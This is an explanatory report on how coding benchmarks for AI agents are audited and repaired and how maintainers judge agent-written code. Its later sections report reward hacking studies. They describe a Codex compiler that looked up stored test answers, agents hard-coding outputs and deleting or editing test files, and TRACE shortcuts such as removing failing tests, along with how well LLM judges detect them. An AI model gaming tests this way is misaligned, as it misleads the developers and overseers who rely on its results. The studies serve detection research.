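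Deng and colleagues had people write a problem statement from the available discussions, commit messages and pull requests, instead of giving agents the raw issue. The writers added a list of requirements based on the reference patch and the tests. The task also names any particular classes or functions that the tests call, which would have prevented the failure in the Pylint example. Other people checked the tests and dropped those that were irrelevant to the task or too broad.

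The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI then audited all 731 of these tasks and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first checked each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. OpenAI had those 286 reviewed in two ways.

In one review, AI agents investigated each task with access to the project's code. They could run tests, study how earlier attempts had failed, and look for conventions in nearby code that would settle an apparent ambiguity. After the agents had made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and decided whether the task was broken. In total, 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were judged broken.

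In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task. They formed their own view from the problem statement, the tests and the reference patch before looking at the automated analysis or the transcript of a model's attempt. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

Both reviews also sorted the faults into categories, and the engineers' judgments overlapped with the categories the agents had flagged in 74% of cases. The largest difference was in low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature and so let incomplete work pass. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), compared with 4.1% (about 30) for the agents.

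The gap may be partly because weak tests leave less evidence. When a test rejects good code, a reviewer can investigate the failed attempt. But bad code that passes looks like a success, so the reviewer has to think of a wrong program that the test would accept.

The 74% overlap overstates how much two independent reviews would agree, because both started from the same filtered list and the engineers could consult the automated analysis. Neither review looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared.

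### Repairing the benchmark

In October 2026, a team from Reflection AI and Scale AI, the company that created SWE-Bench Pro, released a repaired version of the benchmark's public tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), leaving 642 in the new version. The team counted each task once, under the defect that its main edit addressed.

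| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 | 141 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| The instruction gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| The tests are insufficient | 1 | 33 | 34 |
| The grading software or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 | 247 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 | 21 |
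| Total | 391 | 89 | 480 |

The 66% figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because about half of the 480 tasks needed work on the grading software or environment, such as running only the relevant tests so that the grader would not run out of memory. In 156 tasks, or 21% of the original 731, the main defect was tests that went beyond the instruction or contradicted it.

After two rounds of repairs, Dan and colleagues ran two automated audits. In the first, a model compared each task's instruction with its tests and reference patch, without running any code, and flagged 161 tasks. In the second, four combinations of model and agent software attempted every task, and an LLM judge read each failed run to decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. The second audit flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first had missed.

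Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the flags, each working in a programming language they used professionally. They rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks. The most common mistake was a claim that the instruction gave away the solution.

The failed attempts helped reveal a missing requirement in a task from Vuls, a security scanner. The agent had to make the program list the applications installed on a Mac, using the folder's name if an application's own name couldn't be read. One test includes such an application in a folder called `Sample.app`. Two of the agents followed the instruction and reported `Sample.app`, but the test requires `Sample` because the reference patch removes the ending. The engineers added that detail to the instruction. All five systems that Dan and colleagues compared then solved the task, which no agent had done before.

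Dan and colleagues checked such edits by giving the new instruction to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch. The engineer wrote code from the instruction alone, and the edit went into the benchmark only if that code passed the hidden tests. This is a better check than asking someone whether the instruction looks clear, though one engineer's success cannot show that code based on every reasonable reading would pass.

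No agent had solved the original versions of 18 of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions. The leading systems now all solve 15 of those 18. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the whole repaired benchmark. Removing 89 tasks also raised that figure, and memory of the public solutions may have too, but the results for the repaired instructions suggest that much of the earlier difficulty came from the wording.

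When the fault was in the tests, the engineers generally discarded the task. One such task asked for a new cache, a store of recently used data, but its tests covered only failure cases, so a lookup function that always reported finding nothing would have passed. Some weak test suites remained in the repaired version, where *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found wrong patches that pass the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

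### What the later reviewers could see

The developers in 2024 had to judge whether the tests would accept all reasonable solutions, but they saw only one, the reference patch. A reviewer can easily miss that the issue doesn't name a function when the function and the test that calls it are both on the screen. A failed attempt gives the reviewer a second solution to examine, and the reviewer then only has to decide whether that program does what the issue asks. TiCoder simplifies the question in a similar way by asking users about one concrete output at a time.

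In 2024, there were also few agent attempts that could help reveal defective tasks. The best agent solved about 20% of SWE-bench, so a failure was usually weak evidence of a defect in the task. Dan and colleagues observe that some defects become visible only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

The faults OpenAI found in February 2026 can't all be credited to the model attempts, because that audit also used at least six reviewers per task instead of three, rechecked what they flagged, and chose tasks that were likely to be faulty. Nobody has given the same reviewers the same tasks with and without model attempts. The closest comparison is between two automated audits by Dan and colleagues, one of which read the task texts and tests while the other examined failed runs. The two audits both flagged 15 tasks, the first flagged another 146, and the second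 flagged another 39. An audit of failed runs is also poorly suited to finding tests that accept bad code, since it examines only attempts that the tests rejected.

### The reference patch as the standard

These audits compared a task's text with its tests. In the scikit-learn example, a reviewer can rightly call the task unfair because the issue doesn't mention a deprecation warning. But the comparison doesn't show whether users were better off with a warning than with a working `copy` option. The maintainers settled that question in a discussion that the 2024 reviewers were told to ignore. That rule made sense for a benchmark, because the agents couldn't read the discussion either.

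SWE-Bench Pro ties its text even more closely to the existing solution, since its writers took the requirements from the reference patch and the tests. The engineers who repaired it similarly required the instruction to state any behavior that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks. They did not change any reference patch.

Suppose the shop with the 50-euro shipping rule became a task of this kind. Its developers had calculated shipping on the total before discounts, and one of their tests required free shipping for the basket with the voucher. A reviewer would notice that the task description doesn't specify which total to use, and would add "before discounts". A second engineer could then write the function from the revised description and pass every test. But if the shop had meant the total after discounts, the description would now contain the developers' mistake, and comparing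 it with the tests again wouldn't reveal the problem.

Maintainers accepted every reference patch, which Brand and Denain offer as a reason to trust the patches. This is evidence about the requirement, but the maintainers approved code changes in the context of their own discussions, not the problem statements that other people later wrote for SWE-Bench Pro.

The reviewers found many unclear requirements, but they could discard those tasks or look up what the developers had done. A team reviewing an agent's change to the team's own software can usually do neither. SWE-bench Verified also contains few unclear tasks, because OpenAI removed issues its reviewers found vague.

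## Maintainers' verdicts on AI-written changes that pass the tests

In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers, the people who decide what their projects merge, judged code written by AI agents. In the SWE-bench audits, people had judged the tasks and tests instead. METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

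Maintainers often turn down working code because of how it's written, so their rejecting half of the AI-written changes doesn't mean those changes were wrong. The four maintainers in the study also turned down almost a third of the human-written changes they saw, even though their own projects had merged them all.

### How METR ran the reviews

METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. The three projects supply 95 of the 500 problems OpenAI selected for SWE-bench Verified. METR took the AI agents' code changes from the research group Epoch AI's earlier runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

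The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes. METR's counts for the five models add up to 265 changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 match the number of failed changes that maintainers reviewed in a pilot and a later check, which METR left out of its main results.

For the main results, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. That could be unfair to the agents, because OpenAI had found flawed tests in the benchmark. METR's own check found that the tests had rejected a valid change on one issue in 27. Adjusting for this made little difference to the results, but METR hadn't chosen those issues at random.

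METR uploaded each change to a private copy of the project on GitHub, restored to its state before the fix, and mixed in 47 of the developers' own reference patches. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the changes, but METR didn't tell them which. They may have guessed in some cases, because AI-written code has recognizable patterns and a maintainer might remember a change the project had merged. They also reviewed several solutions to the same issue, though METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

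METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would but to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. METR also removed debugging files the agents had left behind. Both decisions favored the agents. The maintainers accepted each change or requested revisions, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the change had progressed toward being mergeable.

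### Correcting for reviewer noise

The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 human-written changes, or about 68%. METR treated this as the best score any author could expect from these reviewers, and divided every model's acceptance rate by it. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore have a corrected score of 50%. The test scores needed no correction, because the human-written reference patches all pass the tests.

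On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable. They rated about 85% of these changes at 80% or more, so at least half of the 15 they rejected must have been rated that high. METR concludes that the last step to acceptance is partly subjective. The developers who judged repair tools' patches for Le and colleagues had also disagreed about some of the correct patches.

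Averaged over the five models, the test score was 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate before the correction and 24.2 points higher after it. The rates in this table are calculated from those two gaps.

| | Passed the tests | Maintainers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | about 58% | about 23% | 34.9 points |
| After correction | about 58% | about 33% | 24.2 points |

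These figures are shares of all issues, including those where the agent's change failed the tests. The maintainers accepted about four in ten of the changes that passed, or a little under six in ten after the correction. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reported that the maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of the passing changes, depending on the model. That range fits the uncorrected figures.

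The correction depends on a small sample, 32 acceptances out of 47, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The corrected gap would shrink to about 15 points at 54% and grow to about 29 at 80%, so it would remain large across this range.

Dividing by 68% also assumes that the maintainers sometimes reject a good change but never accept a bad one. If they made both kinds of mistake, METR's correction somewhat overstates the share of passing changes that deserved to be merged. For example, if they accepted one in ten of the bad changes, that share would be about 51%, rather than the roughly 58% that the correction implies.

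### Whether the gap is growing

METR also fitted a straight line to each measure against the models' release dates. The corrected acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5), a difference that falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Before the correction, the difference was 15.5 points a year (standard error 4.6).

The result also varies between the three projects and depends on which models METR includes. When METR used only models that were the best available at their release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

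| Project | Maintainers | Corrected gap | How much more slowly acceptance rose, in points per year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 points | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 points | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 points | 23.7 (10.5) |

The minus sign means that the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score on scikit-learn, although that difference is also within the noise. METR calls the evidence for a widening gap weak. The gap appears in all three projects, but its size varies a lot. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so it is impossible to tell how much of that variation comes from how strict each reviewer was.

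METR also expressed the gap in time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. These estimates are less stable than the acceptance rates because most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are of similar length.

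### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers chose from three main reasons for a rejection. The examples in this table are invented and use the shop's shipping rule.

| Reason | METR's definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The change doesn't resolve the issue, or it has bugs | Shipping is free only if the total is exactly 60 euros |
| Breaks other code | The change touches unrelated code and damages it | The agent alters a rounding function that the invoices also use, and some invoices are now a cent off |
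| Code quality | The code is verbose or doesn't follow the project's standards | The shipping charge is right, but the agent has rewritten a discount calculation that the project already had |

METR put rejections without a documented reason in a fourth group.

Only the first two reasons concern whether the code is correct. A project can reasonably refuse a change over its quality, since its maintainers will have to work with the code for years, but the duplicated discount calculation would still charge the shop's users the right amount. The 24.2-point gap combines all of these reasons, so it can't be used to estimate how often passing code is wrong.

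The mix of reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found core functionality failures in more of its passing changes. Acceptance barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. Many changes that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. A rising acceptance rate can therefore come from better code quality as well as from more correct code.

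GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Anthropic models. Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from the data company Snorkel AI, shows a similar contrast. It reports a basic success rate and a "tasteful" rate that also includes design preferences and the score from an LLM judge of taste. Ehrenberg (2026) gives these results in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*.

| Model | Basic | Tasteful |
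|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest basic rate of the four models and the lowest tasteful rate. A team judging whether code works would rank the models differently from a team judging whether it is maintainable, and a single merge rate would not show this difference.

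METR's core functionality category is also ambiguous, because it covers two kinds of failure. A maintainer would choose it for the function that recognizes only 60 euros, because that code isn't general. They would also choose it for a function that applies the 50-euro limit before discounts, if they knew that the shop meant the total after discounts. In the second case, the agent has written general code for the wrong requirement. Maintainers are unusually well placed to notice this because they know what the project is for, but METR's categories don't show how often they did.

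### Limits of METR's study

The maintainers reviewed the changes without continuous integration, the automated checks that a project normally runs on every proposed change. METR couldn't run these checks on the old versions of the projects, so it told the maintainers that the changes had passed a grader built from tests. This setup may have led them to look less carefully for functional faults, or to spend more effort on formatting problems that a tool would normally catch.

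Each model also had only one attempt, while the human-written changes in the study had already been through the usual rounds of comments and revision. METR therefore doesn't present its result as a fair comparison of people and AI, or as proof that the models couldn't satisfy a maintainer. It expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems, particularly the failures to follow a project's standards.

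The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then. The study used one benchmark and one agent setup, and the reference patches in its sample changed only about 17 lines on average.

A smaller METR study from 2025 looked at much larger changes. It covered 18 tasks and one model, and the human-written solutions averaged more than 500 lines. METR's own researchers reviewed the code, knowing that AI had written it. The 2026 study improved on this by using actual maintainers, hiding who wrote the code and measuring how often reviewers reject good human work. METR warns against comparing the two results directly because the tasks differed so much in difficulty.

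### FrontierCode: writing the maintainers' standards down

A study like METR's requires maintainers to read every change from every new model. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tried to collect maintainers' judgment once, as written criteria that software can apply repeatedly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark, which Cognition released in June 2026 with 150 tasks.

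More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The agent gets the project's general testing and style rules and a short task description, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. It has to infer the rest from the code, as a human contributor would. The maintainer who created the task has already written down what a mergeable change must do, including requirements the description leaves out.

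FrontierCode uses six grading methods.

| Method | What the grader does | When the change meets the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Adds the benchmark's hidden tests to the project and runs them | All the tests pass |
| Command | Runs a command, such as the project's build or style checker | The command finishes without an error |
| Reverse-classical | Runs the agent's own tests on the original, unfixed code | The tests fail |
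| Adaptive classical | Has a language model adapt the tests or the application code to the agent's solution, then runs the tests | The adapted tests pass |
| Scope | Checks which files the agent changed and by how much, sometimes with a model checking where in a file the edits fall | The change stays within the limits |
| Prompt | Has a language model review the change against an instruction in ordinary language | The model's score reaches a threshold |

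SWE-bench uses the classical method. The reverse-classical method is meant to catch tests that check very little, which agents often write. Suppose the shop's old code charges 5 euros on every order and the agent has to add free shipping. If the agent's test checks only that the function returns a number, it also passes on the old code, and the agent fails the criterion. A test that expects a 60-euro order to ship free would fail on the old code, as it should.

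However, a test can fail on the old code for the wrong reason. If the agent has added a new function, any test that calls it will fail on the old code, where the function doesn't exist, even if the test doesn't check the result. The criterion also can't catch a false oracle. If an agent misread the shop's rule and wrote a test that expects the basket with the voucher to ship free, that test would fail on the old code, which charges 5 euros, and so meet the criterion.

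The adaptive method addresses the problem in the Pylint task, where a correct solution could fail because of a function's name. Cognition's tool, mutagent, has a model edit the test environment or the application so that the tests can run against whatever names or error messages the agent chose. The tests then run as usual. This lets a benchmark accept many different solutions, but the model must not change what each test checks. If it also changed an expected result to match what the agent's code returns, wrong code would pass.

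FrontierCode's scope and prompt criteria cover much of what METR's maintainers would have called code quality. A scope criterion can reject a change that edits unrelated files or adds too many lines. FrontierCode uses an LLM judge, working from the maintainer's instruction, to assess whether the code is readable and follows the project's usual design.

### Blockers and scores

The maintainer decides which criteria should block a merge if a change fails them. A change that fails any of these "blockers" scores zero. A change that passes them all gets a score based on the weights of the criteria it meets. If an agent passed the blockers in three of five runs and scored 80% in each of those three, its average score would be 48%, although a maintainer could have merged its work 60% of the time. FrontierCode also reports the pass rate (60% in this example), but Cognition's headline comparisons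 use the score.

A blocker need not concern correctness. Lu and colleagues give an example from a C++ project called jsonschema, in which the agent had to create a function named `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning the program prints. For a warning of several lines, the maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
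```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and printed the others directly to the error output:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so a test of the program's output can't distinguish them. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the second version would split each message between the file and the screen. The maintainer treated this as a reason to refuse the change, which is sensible for someone who will maintain the code. But its score of zero doesn't mean that the program misbehaves today.

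Another maintainer might not have blocked it. METR's maintainers rejected 15 changes that their projects had merged, so maintainers can disagree about what to accept, or a project's standards can change over time. Written criteria make the grading more consistent because every agent faces the same standard, but that standard still depends on one maintainer's choices. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that designing the criteria is subjective. They expect maintainers to approve any change that meets the criteria, but they report no trial in which maintainers reviewed the graded changes blind, as METR's did.

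### Testing the criteria

Cognition checked FrontierCode's grading criteria for flaws before using them. Each task's author first tried to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. Cognition also had Devin look for ways to cheat. Then the author wrote and ran a valid solution that differed from the reference, to see whether the criteria would reject it unfairly. In OpenAI's 2024 review, developers had to imagine such alternatives instead of writing them.

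Each author also wrote four solutions meant to span the range of scores, so that reviewers could check whether better work scored higher. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then reviewed each task. Researchers also solved a random selection of the tasks themselves to check that the instructions were clear.

Cognition claims that this process led to more accurate grading than SWE-Bench Pro's. Lu and colleagues searched records of agents' attempts at the tasks for wrong solutions that were accepted (false positives) and correct ones that were rejected (false negatives), then compared the rates of both errors across benchmarks.

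They describe the 81% reduction inconsistently, in one place as a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's and in another as 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks. The two claims could differ a great deal, because a grader can easily avoid false positives by becoming stricter, but it would then reject more good code.

Lu and colleagues also don't say how many attempts they examined or who decided which solutions were correct. Judging correctness is hard, as Shen and colleagues found when they rechecked their own labels. In July, OpenAI judged many of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks to be broken, so it was also an easy benchmark to improve on. FrontierCode may well grade more accurately, given how much work went into each task, but the 81% figure is too poorly documented to show by how much.

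Outsiders can't easily check Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark. Cognition doesn't plan to publish the tasks, because models might then learn the solutions in training. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page lists scores for the second version of the benchmark, but the scores come from Cognition's own leaderboard.

### Scores by version

Claude Opus 4.8 was the best model on the first version of the benchmark, scoring 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100, which Cognition calls Main, and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Version 1.1 gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up a solution online. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model scored 46.5% on that version's Main set. The model hadn't changed, so the 12-point rise came from the benchmark or the way Cognition ran it, and scores from different versions aren't comparable.

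Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) introduced harder tasks. They come from 55% more projects than those in version 1.1, and their reference solutions touch 67% more files. The new version also has 43% more blockers. Cognition published scores for the same eight models on both versions.

| Model | Version 1.1, Main | Version 2.0 | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
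| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a higher score on version 2.0, 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

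Cognition has a commercial interest in these rankings because it sells Devin and trains its own coding models, including SWE-2. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model's score on version 1.1, which was within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's at a much lower price. Pan and colleagues write that Cognition applies the same principles of good software engineering in FrontierCode and in training its models. This could give its models an advantage on the benchmark, even if they weren't trained on the benchmark's tasks.

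The results on version 2.0 don't suggest a large bias toward Cognition's own model, SWE-2. It fell from third place to sixth among the eight models, which would be unlikely if Cognition had designed the new version to favor it. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, another company's model, so the two can be compared directly. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 points on version 2.0. If Cognition's training had mainly taught the model to suit the older criteria, that lead should have shrunk.

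### Correctness beyond the description

Version 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. The thoroughness criteria cover behavior that the description doesn't mention but that an agent could work out from the description and the existing code. For example, if the description reports a bug in one part of the program and a closely related part has the same bug, a thorough agent would fix both. Failing these criteria means that the program still gives wrong results on inputs the description didn't mention, which is a functional problem rather than a stylistic one.

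Criteria written by a maintainer capture part of the requirement, because the maintainer has to decide what an agent should have inferred. But they cover only the needs the maintainer thought of while writing them. A person reviewing a new change can notice a problem nobody anticipated, or ask the users what they meant.

While building the new version, Cognition had people and models audit both the reference solutions and the criteria. The auditors often found subtle edge cases in the projects' merged code. The reference solution now differs from the project's own change in 80% of the tasks, up from 60% in the first version. In one case, an agent found a security vulnerability in a project's merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers after a person confirmed it.

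Those differences may not all be corrections of faults. But if merged code often has faults that a closer look would reveal, METR's maintainers may have been right to reject some of the 15 human-written changes. In that case, the 68% figure overstates the noise in their reviews, and the true gap between tests and maintainers is between 24.2 and 34.9 points.

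## Detecting test overfitting by reading the code

METR's maintainers weighed correctness, style and project conventions in a single decision. A narrower question is whether a reader can tell code that solves a problem in general from code that only fits its tests. The difference is easy to see in the shipping function that waives the charge only when the total is exactly 60 euros. Agents now write programs thousands of lines long, and readers' measured performance on agents' work ranges from almost no errors to 36% accuracy.

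Most of these measurements come from studies of reward hacking, so the reviewers judge whether the agent cheated. A team deciding whether to merge a change needs to know whether the code is wrong. The answers can differ, because an honest mistake also fails on untested inputs, and an agent that tampered with its tests may still have written correct code.

### Overfitting in large programs

Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench to measure overfitting in whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. The held-out tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and a held-out test might run one query that does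 all three. The specification states that users will combine features, so the held-out tests are meant to add no new requirement.

Zhao and colleagues define a program's reward hacking gap as the share of visible tests it passes minus the share of held-out tests it passes. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings. The gap grew with the length of the reference version. Its 90th percentile, which one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, length predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

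Four of the programs show how different the faults behind a gap can be.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap, in points | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler A, written by Codex | 97% | 0% | 97 | Looks up stored answers to the visible tests |
| C compiler B, from an earlier step of the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 | Genuine but incomplete |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 | Features work separately but not together |
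| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 | Accepts invalid programs |

Anyone who read compiler A's code would see that it was a lookup table. Codex had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Compiler A looked up its input in that table and emitted code that printed the saved output. The search software directing Codex already had compiler B, with 7,900 lines of real compiler code, but selected compiler A because it passed more visible tests.

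The database is harder to judge. Its code for joining, grouping and filtering looks reasonable piece by piece, but the pieces share no record of which columns exist, so the grouping code can't find a column that came from a joined table. A reader has to follow a column name from one part of the program to another to notice this.

Overfitting would be harder still to detect in Claude's C Compiler. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under human supervision, working toward a large public test suite that contains only valid C programs. The compiler handles over 97% of SpecBench's valid combinations of features, but it accepts code that the C language forbids, such as a `break` outside any loop. A reader would have to notice that a check is missing when no line of the program indicates it.

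A reader can spot deliberate exploits like the lookup table at once, but they were rare in the selection of programs that Zhao and colleagues inspected. Mishandled edge cases and features that fail to work together were much more common.

The gap doesn't measure intent, and "reward hacking" is a harsh name for much of what it captures, because combining features may be harder than building them one by one. When Zhao and colleagues added combination tests to the visible suite, the database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the C compiler's rose by 25 points, and several others hardly changed. A small gap also doesn't mean that a program works, since some compilers that didn't function at all had a gap of zero.

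### Held-out tests and readers on the same programs

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) directly compared held-out tests with readers of the code. An agent had ten minutes for each of 154 hard programming-contest problems. It worked in a folder with the problem statement, a test script and some of the test cases, and could read or edit all of them. Without telling the agent, the researchers had removed 30% of the original test cases, up to ten per problem, to use as held-out tests.

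They looked for shortcuts by running the held-out tests, checking whether the agent had edited the test files, and asking LLM judges to read the final program alongside the problem statement. If any check flagged a possible shortcut, a person reviewed the case.

Gabor and colleagues distinguish hard-coded answers from heuristic solutions, which handle many inputs with a rule that isn't correct in general. One heuristic solution works out small cases by brute force and returns 0 for every large one, because 0 is usually right.

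Nine of the 154 problems had faulty tests, which contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several correct answers. The table covers the other 145 problems and three agents: Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. It includes only programs that passed the visible tests. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Classification | Passed the held-out tests | Failed at least one |
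|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 258 | 4 |
| Hard-coded answers or edited tests | 1 | 2 |
| Heuristic solution | 3 | 3 |
| Test file deleted after the program had passed | 5 | 0 |

Reading the code exposed three wrong programs that the held-out tests missed. They were Claude Code's heuristic solutions, and they passed because the benchmark's tests covered the possible inputs poorly. The held-out tests were a random selection from the same collection as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps in coverage. SpecBench's held-out tests are a stronger check because they were designed to differ from the visible ones.

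The held-out tests also caught programs that a reader looking for shortcuts would accept. Of the four honest attempts that failed, three were too slow and one missed an edge case. Gabor and colleagues count these as false alarms because none involved cheating, but a team that wants working code would count them as correct. Counted that way, the table contains 12 wrong programs. The held-out tests exposed nine of them, and a perfect detector of hard-coding and heuristics would have found eight.

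In the other six cases, Gemini's programs were correct, and the concern is what it did to the test files. It deleted the test file in five runs, apparently as routine cleanup, and edited the test script in the sixth.

### How few cases the judges' scores rest on

Gabor and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are highly effective and that held-out tests add little. They compared seven judges on the 308 programs that Codex and Claude Code wrote.

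| Judge | False alarms, sound tests | Misses, sound tests | False alarms, faulty tests | Misses, faulty tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The best judges made almost no errors on problems with sound tests, but those problems included only four hard-coded programs. A judge that misses a third of all hard-coded programs would still catch all four about one time in five. Gabor and colleagues report 12 hard-coded programs in total, though the published counts add up to 11.

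The number of misses is also a minimum, because people reviewed the programs that at least one detector had flagged, 27 problems in all, and only spot-checked the rest. If every judge and both automatic checks missed a shortcut, the program was most likely counted as honest. Gabor and colleagues think this probably did not happen often, which is plausible for short contest solutions but a much less safe assumption for a large project.

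The other seven cases came from the nine problems with faulty tests. An agent can hardly pass some of those tests without hard-coding, because the expected answer is arbitrary. So hard-coded answers are a reason to check the tests as well as the code.

Both of GPT-5's misses were on a programming problem with an incorrect test case. The judges saw the problem statement and the program but not the tests, so they couldn't tell that an odd-looking branch matched a test, and may have taken it for an ordinary mistake. In one of GPT-5's false alarms, Claude's program compared its result with a list of known values, which looks like hard-coding. But the program had already computed the right answer and used the list only to choose how many decimal places to print, because the tests required a different number each time.

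### What a detection score of 63% means

Results were much worse on TRACE, a benchmark from the company Patronus AI. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) describes its 517 transcripts of an agent's work, which include the agent's messages to the user, its commands and their output. The agent takes a shortcut in 268 of them and works honestly in the other 249. There are 54 kinds of shortcut, including deleting a failing test and extending a time limit instead of making slow code faster.

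Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, with instructions to have each shortcut emerge gradually and be hard to spot. Three software engineers then reviewed them, and about 81% of the transcripts passed.

The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it was given one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Deshpande and colleagues define this score as macro F1, although they also call it a detection rate and write that GPT-5.2 detects 63% of the hacks. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. The macro score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the shortcuts and one for recognizing the honest transcripts.

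Very different judges can get the same macro F1. These three invented judges would all score 63% on the full set of 517 transcripts.

| Invented judge | Shortcuts caught | Honest transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 35% | 0% |
| Even-handed | 63% | 37% |
| Suspicious | 100% | 67% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was a cautious judge of single transcripts, with perfect precision and very poor recall. The few alarms from such a judge can be useful even when its overall score is low. A judge that raised no false alarms and caught 12% of the shortcuts would score about 45%, while flipping a coin would score about 50%.

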